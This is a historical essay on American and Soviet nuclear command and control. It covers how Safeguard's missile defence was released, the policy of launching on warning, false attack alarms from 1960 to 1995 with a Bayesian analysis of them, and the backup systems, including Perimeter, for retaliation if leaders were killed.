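The Army had previously relied on keeping the officers responsible for release close to the weapon. With Safeguard, release authority came from Colorado, but the missiles were in North Dakota, some in fields up to 25 miles from the computer that launched them. Release also had to be faster than for any earlier system the Nuclear Weapon System Safety Committee had reviewed.

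The centre's commander gave a further permission, Hostile Identification Enable, from a console, and it applied to the whole system. Its name suggests that it allowed the computers to label the objects they tracked as hostile. The air defence rules of 1957 had required an officer to make that judgement about each aircraft, whereas in Safeguard an officer apparently only authorised the computers to start making such judgements.

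Most of the commander's other controls restricted firing. He could hold back every Spartan at once, and Nuclear Enable Inhibit, judging by its name, let him block the enabling of nuclear weapons throughout the system. For individual targets, Hold Fire and Cease Engage presumably prevented or ended an engagement, while Force Intercept ordered one. A second officer, the Tactical Director, could also hold fire or cease engaging, and chose the system's mode of defence.

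| Control | Applies to | What happens if nobody uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Employment Authority | Whole system | No interceptor can fire |
| Launch-enable message | Whole system, through a switch in each cell | No interceptor can fire |
| Hostile Identification Enable | Whole system | Probably no engagement begins |
| Nuclear Enable Inhibit | Whole system | The release stands |
| Spartan Hold Fire | All Spartans | The computers may fire Spartans |
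| Hold Fire | One target | The computers may fire at it |
| Cease Engage | One target | The engagement continues |
| Force Intercept | One target | The computers choose whether to engage |

People were therefore in the loop for the release of the system and on the loop for each shot. Bell Laboratories wrote that the sequence required no manual action apart from system release, and that man was "a controller rather than an operator".

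How much control the officers had over a single shot depended on the interceptor. For a Spartan, they might have had minutes to look at a track and press Hold Fire. For a Sprint, on the figures above, they would have had to press it within seconds of the radar identifying the warhead, or else earlier, by guessing which of the dozens of objects arriving together was the warhead.

The choice of hardware also shows that the designers expected the battle to take place at the radar and missile sites. They gave these sites spare processors and memory, but gave the command centre in Colorado a single processor with no backup. Bell Laboratories justified this by noting that the centre did not control radars or missiles in flight, so a failure there would hardly weaken the defence. That seems right for the period after the president had released the system, as officers in North Dakota also had their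 own consoles. It is less convincing for the period before release, because the Nuclear Employment Authority passed through the centre's computer. A fault there could have delayed the release, which was the one human step the defence required.

### Whether the release had to come in advance

The few seconds in the last row of the first table apply to each individual shot, which the computers handled. The president had to decide only once, for the whole system, so the row does not show that he had to authorise Safeguard before any attack.

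There might have been time to ask the president before firing at missiles launched from Soviet territory. In Blair's modern timeline, the president is receiving a briefing ten minutes after a launch. A warhead that lands at minute 30 would come within range of the long-range radar at about minute 22. That would leave roughly twelve minutes for a decision before the radar detected it, although telephone links and procedures may have been slower in 1970. In 1969 the Defense Department considered its warning of Soviet intercontinental missiles adequate, and it was preparing a new satellite to improve it.

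The case for advance authority is stronger for submarine missiles. If a missile took 15 minutes to arrive, only about five minutes would remain after the briefing to make the decision, send the coded messages and fly the interceptor to its target. A missile on a low, flattened path would arrive sooner, and the department worried that such missiles could destroy bombers before they took off. This was a real problem for the full twelve-site system Nixon proposed, which was meant to protect bomber bases and Washington as well. It was less pressing for the silos in North Dakota, far from either ocean.

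The equipment also allowed a president to release the system during a crisis, before any missile was launched, and withdraw the authority when the crisis passed. This would have kept the decision with the president and removed the need for a call during an attack. But while the release lasted, a false track could have led to a nuclear explosion without further human approval, which was also the main danger of permanent advance authority.

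In 1969 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) published an argument against Safeguard on the grounds that it needed a "hair trigger" to fire at the right second after standing ready for years, but also a trigger stiff enough to ignore false alarms and require permission from the highest authority. Safeguard's designers addressed this conflict with two triggers, a stiff one for the system and a light one for each missile. This was a reasonable solution if the president had time to release the system. Otherwise, an officer would have had to release it for him, or he would have had to release it beforehand.

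### What officials told Congress

When Packard and Foster testified on 8 April 1970, Daniel Flood, a Democratic congressman from Pennsylvania, came close to asking who would fire Safeguard's missiles. He worried that the system might shoot down a Soviet spacecraft on its way to the Moon or Venus. Foster replied that it would fire only at objects that were going to land in the United States.

Flood found a gap in this rule, which had been set in advance. He pointed out that, under an international agreement, a spacecraft in trouble could come down anywhere. Another congressman, Robert Sikes, supposed that the Soviet government would quickly warn Washington about a stray craft, and Foster said, "I would hope so."

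Foster then said that the long-range radar alone would give some minutes of "decision time" (the published transcript omits the number) before a Spartan had to be launched, and that other warning systems would give considerably more. Packard saw no problem, and added that a spacecraft would probably appear as a single object, unlike a large attack. That would distinguish a spacecraft from a full Soviet strike, but not necessarily from an accidental launch, which Safeguard was also supposed to stop and which might look exactly like one returning spacecraft.

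Neither man said in this exchange whether the president, a general or the officer on duty would use the decision time. The subject does not appear in the minutes of the National Security Council meeting of 5 March 1969 either. Nixon and his advisers spent nearly two hours discussing China, the cost and the effect on arms talks.

It is therefore unclear whether officials intended to delegate the release in advance. The Bell Laboratories history suggests that the decision would be made during the attack, since it describes the main task after detecting a threat as arranging the system's timely release. But engineers wrote the history, and their equipment would have worked the same way if the commander in Colorado had held standing permission. He may have held it, since Johnson's instructions of 1964 had given such permission for attacks from space, and Nixon might have kept them in force.

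Sentinel's designers had also wanted authority to rest at the lowest level with enough data to use it, and a site defending against warheads in their final dive could act on its own. This authority was probably for running the battle after nuclear release, not for ordering the release itself, because the passage deals with radars, tracks and the assignment of missiles.

Officials seem to have worried less about firing an interceptor by mistake than about failing to stop an incoming warhead. Packard compared the heat from a Spartan explosion to "a warm burst of sunshine", and Foster noted that the Soviet Union had tested very large warheads above its own territory without evidence of injuries. Spartan's switches did protect people on the ground by blocking an explosion below a safe height. But according to a written answer for the committee, if a 25-megaton Soviet warhead exploded high up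 as Safeguard intercepted it, the heat might ignite dry forest and cause third-degree burns, though this would still be far better than an explosion at its intended height.

These answers left out the political effect of destroying a spacecraft and its crew with a nuclear weapon. Soviet radars would have detected a large nuclear explosion in space, and Soviet commanders might have taken it for an attempt to blind them before an attack.

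The president would also have had to trust a system that nobody could fully test. By April 1970 the Army had launched 38 Sprints, with 19 complete successes, nine partial ones and ten failures. Later trials in the Pacific included interceptions of real missiles. According to *Chapter 5. SAFEGUARD System Evaluation*, however, the testers could not send as many targets as a real attack would contain, and they could not reproduce the nuclear explosions that might blind the radars. They simulated both instead, so the programs were least proven for a large nuclear attack, when people would have had the least time to correct them.

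### The defence of Moscow

The Soviet Union had a working missile defence several years before the United States. American officials called its interceptor Galosh. In an April 1970 speech printed by the House Committee on Appropriations, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird said 64 launchers around Moscow were believed to be operational, along with early-warning and tracking radars. The Soviet Union was also testing an improved long-range interceptor. Richard Helms, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency, told Nixon the system was directed entirely against the United States.

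Foster explained that American planners considered it too risky to try to black out the Soviet radars with nuclear explosions, and planned instead to send enough warheads to use up the interceptors. The Soviet system had 64 launchers and no reloads, so the sixty-fifth warhead would get through even if every interceptor destroyed a warhead.

Packard worried that the Soviet Union could adapt its air defence network for use against missiles. The network, which the Americans called Tallinn, had more than 1,000 launchers. He gave this uncertainty as the reason for putting several warheads on each American missile. A defence that could stop only a few dozen warheads at best thus helped to justify adding far more than that to the American force.

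American testimony about Moscow's missile defences covered launchers, radars and tests, but not who could order the interceptors to fire, whether Soviet leaders had given that authority in advance, or how much of an engagement the computers ran. Soviet defenders must have had a similar amount of time to respond, since American warheads flew just as fast, but Soviet designers may have divided the work between people and machines differently.

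### Why Safeguard closed

Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on 26 May 1972 (Lang, 2017, *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*). It allowed each country two defended areas, one around its capital and one around missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. Congress decided not to pay for a defence of Washington, which left only the site near Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota. A 1974 agreement then limited each country to one area.

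A hundred interceptors could do little against the force the Soviet Union was building. Foster had shown Congress film of a test in which one large Soviet missile, the SS-9, released three warheads. Thirty-four SS-9s would carry 102 warheads, enough to exhaust the site even if every interceptor destroyed its target, and by February 1970 the Soviet Union had more than 275 in place or under construction. An attacker could also aim at the radars. Packard had told the committee that a smaller Soviet missile, the SS-11, was already effective against them, and Grand Forks had only one radar of each kind.

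Safeguard had made more sense as the first part of a larger system. Packard had defended the early sites partly because they would let a president expand the defence if arms talks failed, and that reason disappeared once the talks succeeded. The system was still expensive. In 1970 the Army had estimated that two sites would cost $4.6 billion to build and about $100 million a year to run.

The Army began installing Sprints in North Dakota in June 1974, and the site became fully operational in the autumn of 1975. The House of Representatives voted to shut it down almost immediately. Safeguard left service in February 1976, but the Air Force kept the long-range radar running to warn of missile attacks.

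## False attack warnings and launch on warning, 1960 to 1995

When Safeguard closed in 1976, the Minuteman silos lost the only interceptors that had ever protected any of them. Some opponents of missile defence had already suggested that firing the missiles before Soviet warheads arrived would be a cheaper way to save them. In 1969 Lawrence Lynn, an analyst on the National Security Council staff, drafted arguments for the White House to use against this idea. The White House wanted to call firing on warning "dangerous and irresponsible" because the sensors produced so many false reports. According to the National Security Archive, Lynn noted that half of the initial reports from one kind of radar were false, and that a new infrared satellite might give one false alarm a year.

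Ten years later, launch on warning was an option in the American war plan that took effect on 1 October 1979. In the next nine months, three false alarms and one misjudged Soviet test launch led senior officers to confer by telephone to decide whether the country was under attack.

### Why silos created pressure to fire early

A concrete silo can protect a missile from a nuclear explosion some distance away. When each missile carried only one warhead, an attacker gained little by aiming at silos, because he used up at least one missile for each one he destroyed. A missile with several accurate warheads could destroy several silos. The United States had about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, so 334 large Soviet SS-9s could destroy them all if each carried three warheads and every warhead destroyed a silo. In practice the Soviet Union would need more, since some warheads would fail or miss. In 1971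 the Defense Department expected it to have enough by the mid-1970s, while intelligence analysts expected this to happen later.

In 1970 Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary who was negotiating arms limits with the Soviet Union, saw three options. The United States could build a force able to strike first, it could launch on warning, or it could give up land-based missiles and rely on submarines. He thought that launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, but that the government might be forced into it.

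Submarines could threaten Soviet cities whatever happened to the silos, but the Air Force had other uses for Minuteman. In 1964 it listed 600 "time-urgent" targets, including Soviet bomber bases and missile sites, which it wanted to destroy before they could endanger the United States or its allies. A missile meant for such a target loses much of its value if it is launched late. The pressure to fire early therefore came partly from the choice of targets, as well as from the danger to the silos.

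In 1960, the National Security Council's planning staff pointed out that a bomber that took off on a doubtful warning could turn back, but a ballistic missile could not (Burr, 2001, *Launch on Warning*). The staff doubted that a president would fire missiles solely on information from a warning system, and wanted detectors that would report actual nuclear explosions on American soil.

### How the option entered the war plans

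Robert McNamara reportedly said the United States would never launch on warning while he was defence secretary, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to ensure that enough survived an attack. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, was more open to the idea. In 1968 its planners called firing on warning the best military answer to one kind of Soviet submarine attack, but "politically unacceptable".

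Infrared satellites made launch on warning more practical in the early 1970s by extending the warning of a Soviet land-based attack from about 15 minutes to nearly 30. Blair has said that he practised it a hundred times as a Minuteman officer between 1972 and 1974, before it was a formal option. Senior officials also liked to keep Moscow unsure whether the United States would launch on warning. At a 1975 meeting Brent Scowcroft, President Gerald Ford's national security adviser, said it was no disadvantage to appear irrational to the Soviet Union on this subject.

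Under President Jimmy Carter, the Pentagon studied the option and found it a poor way to protect the missiles. Its analysts acknowledged that the president could decide within minutes to retaliate, but wrote that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so." Defense Secretary Harold Brown still supported it as an interim measure to strengthen deterrence. The October 1979 version used only Minuteman missiles, and planners added bombers and submarines in the 1980s.

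The term "launch under attack" was ambiguous. Some officials used it for a launch that would wait until sensors had detected nuclear explosions, so a computer fault alone could not trigger it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff used it to mean launch on warning, which made the decision depend entirely on the warning system.

President Ronald Reagan's policy was not to rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", while leaving Soviet planners unsure what he would do. Launch on warning may not have worked against the fastest attacks. A 1981 study found that no combination of systems and procedures could allow time for a warning, a decision and a launch order in the three and a half minutes before submarine-launched missiles began hitting command centres.

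It is harder to establish whether the Soviet Union planned to launch on warning. In 1970 the chief Soviet arms negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, remarked that new warning systems would let governments launch their silo-based missiles before an enemy struck. American intelligence later estimated that up to 70 per cent of Soviet intercontinental missiles could launch within about three minutes. But missiles that can launch quickly have other uses too. The Soviet Union hardened some of them so that they could be fired after the first nuclear explosions, and it built Perimeter, a system for ordering retaliation if its leaders were dead. Blair argues that launch on warning became central to Soviet plans once the sensors improved. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, argues that the Soviet Union never had such a posture. The National Security Archive finds no definitive evidence that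 it did, though President Vladimir Putin's remarks in October 2018 strongly suggest that Russia has one now.

### The moon over Greenland, October 1960

On 5 October 1960 a new American radar at Thule, in Greenland, detected the moon rising over Norway and reported it as a massive Soviet missile attack. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) gives the reported certainty as 99.9 per cent.

A radar measures distance by timing its echoes. An echo from a missile 4,800 km away returns in about three hundredths of a second, while one from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds. If the radar has sent out new pulses in the meantime, its computer can match the late echo to a newer pulse and calculate much too short a distance, which is probably what happened at Thule.

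Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports that NORAD went to its highest alert. Officers soon realised that the warning was false. They had reason to doubt it because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting. The 99.9 per cent figure is very unlikely to have taken his visit into account. It presumably described how well the echoes matched missiles rather than the probability of an attack.

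### A dying satellite and a simulated war, autumn 1979

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, two days after the new option took effect, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned William Odom, military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described the "very chilling experience" of listening to NORAD repeat its confidence in the system and wondering how to use the four or five minutes left.

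Under the rules, the duty officer should have brought Brzezinski and Brown into the call, but he waited. No second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact passed. The radar had detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. Odom took some comfort from the telephone link, which could have connected the president at once, but noted that the president would have had only uncertain data to go on.

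On 9 November, NORAD was testing software on the computers it used for real warnings when test data simulating a mass attack entered the live warning system. The simulated missiles appeared on screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but did not get the money.

According to Brown's explanation to Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that NORAD's display did not match sensor data that they received directly. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, while the radars showed none and the satellites had detected no launches. Brown wrote that a conference of senior officers conclusively judged the attack false in less than six minutes.

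By then, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Brown stated that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their aircraft. Brown had better access to the commands' reports, but he also had a motive to reassure Carter. Records released by the National Security Archive list 1,400 missiles on the screens and indicate that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's figure of six minutes.

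The cause is less clear than newspapers suggested when they blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, wrote that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure, and that human error, computer error or both might have caused it.

The best-known story about that night may describe a false alarm in 1980 instead. Robert Gates, who worked on Carter's staff and later led the Central Intelligence Agency, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. In Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang a third time to say that other sensors showed nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates the calls to November 1979, while Burr had earlier placed them in 1980. The later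 date has some support because an alarm on 3 June 1980 began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington and was caused by a fault that turned zeros into twos, which could easily produce a figure such as 2,200.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The US government replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the reply insulting. He said false alerts were not rare and was disturbed by the government's complacency about them.

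### The faulty chip, May and June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May 1980 a small computer that prepared the messages began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter, gives the timing of two false alerts. On 28 May SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted. On 3 June it showed two submarine-launched missiles, and soon 200. SAC ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft within two minutes and had them start their engines. Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. After twelve minutes the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles and then 220 more,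 all of which had supposedly landed.

The false numbers never appeared on NORAD's screen because its data took a different route. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 Senate inquiry by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, gives three reasons why the officers doubted the warning. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and the command posts had received different numbers.

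The Pentagon's duty officer called a conference of senior officers, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. In response, the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off, as the procedure required, and it left the ground after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first false display.

On 6 June NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the fault came back. A new program meant to catch it failed. SAC's crews started their engines again, and their alert lasted 17 minutes. Brown told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious".

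Engineers traced the problem to a chip that cost 46 cents, although they could not make it fail again in tests. The chip is only part of the explanation, because a stray two would not have looked like a missile if NORAD had used an ordinary test message. NORAD also had no display of what it was sending to the other command posts. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), attributed the June alarms to insufficient checks on outgoing messages and the November alarm to faulty procedures.

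NORAD changed the message format, added the missing display and built a separate test centre for $16 million. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

### How often officers had to decide

American officers assessed possible attacks in three levels of telephone conference. Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences held from January 1979 to June 1980.

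| Type of conference | Who took part | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 147 |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers as well | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | 0 |

Most of the 3,703 routine conferences followed sensor adjustments or detections of something other than a threatening or ambiguous launch, not computer faults. Possible threats came up about twice a week, and duty officers settled nearly all of them.

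Three of the four threat assessment conferences concerned the false alarms of 3 October, 9 November and 3 June. The other, in March 1980, concerned a Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands that included four real missile launches. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the area where one missile might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. An early estimate of a missile's path covers many possible landing points, so a harmless test can briefly look like an attack.

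GAO listed a fifth conference, on 6 June 1980. This seems to be a mistake, since a White House memorandum written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), states that officers kept the alarm below that level.

### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 were relatively easy to check because the satellites, which should have detected an attack first, had detected nothing. The false Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came from the satellites themselves.

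Shortly after midnight, the computers at a command bunker south of Moscow reported the launch of an American intercontinental missile, then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. By his own account he was far from certain, but he reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he distrusted the satellite system, which had only recently entered service. Ground radars could not yet have detected real missiles at that distance, and once enough time had passed for them to do so, they detected nothing. Investigators concluded that the satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust.

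The timing made such a mistake more dangerous. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and NATO was about to deploy new American missiles in Europe.

Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his report was one step in a longer process, although many accounts say that he alone prevented a nuclear war. Senior officers and the political leadership would have had to accept the warning and order retaliation. They could have waited for radar data, and they would have seen that the warning showed only five missiles. If Podvig is right that the Soviet Union did not plan to launch on warning, an attack report from the bunker would have been even less likely to lead to war.

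Petrov's decision still mattered because, if he had endorsed the alarm, tired and frightened leaders with less technical knowledge than Petrov would have had perhaps ten minutes to judge that it was false. Few Soviet records of the night are public, and most of the story comes from the recollections of Petrov and other retired officers. The evidence suggests that he stopped a false warning from going further, but it does not show that a launch would otherwise have followed.

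### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews saw an object that resembled a missile from an American submarine. A single missile was a more plausible threat here than in 1983, because Russian planners feared that an attack might begin with one nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere to blind their radars. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

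The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The briefcase is a portable terminal for consulting on a launch. Within minutes the radars showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. It came down in the sea near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch.

Some writers consider this the closest any country has come to launching on a false warning. If Yeltsin's account is accurate, the alarm reached the head of state, which none of the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 did. But activating the briefcase may have been an early precaution, like starting bombers' engines, and there is no public evidence that Yeltsin considered ordering a launch. He may also have wanted to look decisive while his war in Chechnya was going badly. Relations with the United States were good, and a single rocket gave him little reason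 to fire before radar could establish whether it was an attack. The incident seems to have been a serious failure of notification, but it is unknown how near Russia came to a launch.

### How probable an attack is after an alarm

Bayes' rule shows how much a warning should change someone's estimate that an attack is under way:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

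The vertical bar means "given". To use the rule, suppose that a real attack happens once a century on average, that a sensor always detects it, and that the sensor also gives one false alarm a year, the rate that Lynn expected from the new satellite. The once-a-century figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true rate of attacks.

An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to reach its target, and a year has 17,520 half-hours. One attack a century therefore means a chance of 1 in 1,752,000 in any half-hour, and one false alarm a year means a chance of 1 in 17,520. With these figures, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 1 per cent that an attack is real after one alarm. This is because the sensor gives one true alarm and 100 false ones in a century, so one alarm in 101 is true.

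If a second sensor has the same error rate, and its false alarms are independent of the first one's, each of the first sensor's 100 false alarms has a 1 in 17,520 chance of falling in the same half-hour as one from the second. Both sensors would therefore give a false alarm in the same half-hour 0.0057 times a century on average, compared with one real attack. If both report an attack, the probability that it is real is 1 ÷ 1.0057, or 99.4 per cent.

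The result is very different if the sensors share a fault. If one in ten of each sensor's false alarms comes from a common cause, such as a computer that processes data from both, the two sensors will give false alarms together about ten times a century. The probability of a real attack after both alarms is then only 1 in 11.

| Evidence | False agreements or alarms per century | Probability that the attack is real |
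|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 100 | 1% |
| Two sensors, fully independent | 0.0057 | 99.4% |
| Two sensors, 1% of false alarms shared | 1 | 50% |
| Two sensors, 10% shared | 10 | 9% |
| Two sensors, all shared | 100 | 1% |

In the 1970s analysts at McDonnell Douglas, an aerospace company, called the chance of matching false alarms from two different kinds of sensor "infinitesimal". The second row supports this, but even a 1 per cent overlap in the causes of error reduces near-certainty that an attack is real to about even odds. On 3 June 1980, for example, SAC and the Pentagon both saw missiles on their screens, but one faulty minicomputer had supplied both, so the second screen added almost no evidence of an attack.

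If a second sensor would miss a real attack only once in a hundred times and it detects nothing, the probability of an attack falls from the 1 per cent after the first alarm to about 1 in 10,000. That is why officers could dismiss the American alarms so quickly. But this reasoning holds only if the second sensor has had time to detect something. As Petrov found, the absence of a radar detection means little in the first minutes after a satellite alarm, and on Blair's timeline the president starts deliberating before American radars have confirmed an attack.

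The estimate also depends on politics. If leaders in a crisis thought an attack was a hundred times more likely than usual, one alarm from one sensor would reasonably raise their estimate to 50 per cent instead of 1 per cent, even though the sensor was working exactly as before.

### Safeguards or luck

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war in June 1980. The machines had produced false information, but people had judged it correctly and prevented any irreversible action. Starting the bombers' engines was a sensible precaution, because an attack would destroy aircraft still on the ground, and the crews could not attack without further orders from senior leaders. Brown took a similar view of November 1979. A column in Warrior Maven argues that claims of a near miss are greatly exaggerated, and points out that no one had ever convened a missile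 attack conference.

The records mostly support this view of the American cases. In every case, people checked the warning against other evidence instead of simply accepting what the screen showed, an error known as automation bias. No alarm reached the president while officers still believed it, unless the National Security Archive's records on the eighth minute of the November alarm mean more than Brown admitted.

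GAO was more concerned than the senators, and wrote that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". In 1985 it told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgements are compatible with the senators' conclusion, because an alert can be dangerous without coming close to a nuclear launch.

The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, criticises the official confidence more deeply. He argues that if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious confrontation, officers might have been jumpier and sent the bombers into the air. He also thinks that blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape let officials avoid asking whether they had designed the system badly. Such a coincidence was plausible, since the Soviet submarine exercise that led to a conference in March 1980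 came less than three months before the chip failed. If the two had happened on the same night, the sensors would have shown real launches while the screens falsely showed hundreds.

Soviet officers might also have noticed the American precautions and taken some of their own. When journalists raised this possibility in 1980, an unnamed American defence official could not rule it out and said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do." In calm times, a few dozen bombers with their engines running might only have puzzled Moscow. During a crisis, they could have made a Soviet false alarm look more believable, and each side would then have taken the other's precautions as further evidence of an attack.

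The checks worked, but they were never tested in the conditions the launch option was meant for. All the alarms from 1979 to 1995 came when neither side had other strong reasons to expect an attack within the hour, even in the tense autumn of 1983. Officers could therefore treat the warning as probably false and look for the fault. It is uncertain how well they would have done in a crisis like October 1962, with missiles ready to launch and the president on the line.

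False alarms also created a risk that officers would fail to recognise a real attack. Hart and Goldwater noticed some confusion at the command posts after the officers had decided that the June data were false, and asked whether the officers could have recognised a real attack that began with similarly nonsensical data. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause people to ignore a real one.

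## Retaliation if the leaders are killed: the American and Soviet systems

Launch on warning works only if someone with authority is alive to give the order. An attacker might therefore aim at the leaders before the silos, in what strategists call a decapitation strike. In 1960 a Pentagon research group concluded that even a few weapons hitting the central command could be catastrophic for American retaliation. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a history for the Defense Department, pointed out that the president's legal successors usually worked in Washington too. A single strike could therefore kill all of them.

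American planners mostly prepared for the possible killing of their leaders by looking for more people who could order retaliation and more ways to send the order. The Soviet Union combined a small crew in a bunker with a good deal of automation. Its system, Perimeter, which Western writers call the Dead Hand, is the closest thing to automatic nuclear launch in the public record.

### Who would act for the president

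In 1960 the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed that emergency authority pass from the president or vice-president to the defence secretary or his deputy, and then to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs or the senior service chief. A year later they asked for an "explicit retaliatory doctrine", a plan that the president would approve beforehand and his subordinates would carry out after a stated event, such as an all-out attack. A task force led by General Partridge wanted an Emergency Representative of the President to take over the president's war powers if neither the president nor a successor was available.

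Officials in the Pentagon and White House opposed Partridge's plan, and all these schemes had weaknesses. A deputy might be no more likely to survive than the president, and fixed instructions could be wrong for a small or accidental attack. Surviving commanders also lacked the sensors and communications to tell whether the country was under full attack, or whether its leaders were dead or only out of contact.

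Wainstein and colleagues, who worked from classified records, found that no such doctrine was formally issued in the 1960s. They added that if a president had quietly given his commanders such instructions, it was "one of the best-kept secrets in government". Eisenhower and Johnson had both done so, but the historians either did not know this or could not say it.

### American aircraft and radio rockets

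A command post in the air is hard to hit, because an attacker does not know where it will be when a missile arrives. From February 1961 until July 1990, SAC always kept one aloft with a general on board, under the code name Looking Glass. If an attack destroyed the underground centres that controlled the Minuteman missiles, a crew in the air could launch the missiles by radio through an antenna at the silo, according to *UHF Radio Receiver*, a page on a website about the Minuteman.

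In September 1961 SAC asked for a further backup, a rocket that would broadcast launch orders from space. Three sites in Nebraska began operating small versions in July 1963. In late 1967 the Air Force installed the permanent version, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, in place of the nuclear warheads on Minuteman II missiles in Missouri. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Emergency Rocket Communications System* puts the initial number of missiles at six, rising to as many as 12 by the mid-1980s, while Hill Air Force Base's *ERCS System* puts the initial number at ten.

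Each rocket carried two radio transmitters that could send a recorded order for up to 30 minutes to all bombers and missile bases in line of sight. Crews loaded the messages from cassettes, and officers in airborne command posts could also launch the rockets, according to The War Zone's *This ICBM-Launched Satellite Could Transmit Nuclear Codes When Nothing Else Was Left*.

Only the broadcast was automatic. Someone with authority had to order an attack first, and the crews who received the message had to check it and turn their keys. If everyone with authority had died before giving an order, the rockets would have stayed in their silos. The Air Force retired the rockets in 1991, when secure communications satellites had made them unnecessary.

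### How Perimeter would have worked

Soviet planners began work on Perimeter in the 1970s, and it entered service in January 1985. The most careful public description is *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in Podvig's book on Russian nuclear forces. Combined with later accounts, it gives this sequence:

1. **Activation.** The supreme commander issues a "preliminary command", normally after the early-warning system reports an attack. This connects the parts of the command system so that a launch order can pass through them. Probably at the same time, the commander authorises certain command posts to retaliate without him if the conditions below hold.
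2. **Detection of explosions.** Seismic and other sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. **Loss of contact.** Equipment checks whether the command post can still communicate with the leadership and the General Staff, the highest military body. If it can, and no further sign of attack appears for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, the system shuts down, according to HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a wiki page.
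4. **Decision by the duty crew.** If the sensors have registered explosions and the lines are dead, authority passes to the officers on duty in a protected bunker. They decide whether to send the launch order.
5. **Command rockets.** Rockets carrying radios take off and broadcast the order and its codes for 20 to 50 minutes as they fly over the missile bases.
6. **Launch.** Surviving silo missiles fire without any action by their own crews. Submarines and bombers can receive the order too, probably through relay stations.

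The last step differs greatly from the American system, in which the rockets sent a message to launch crews, who could have refused or questioned the order. A Soviet silo crew would have had no part in the launch.

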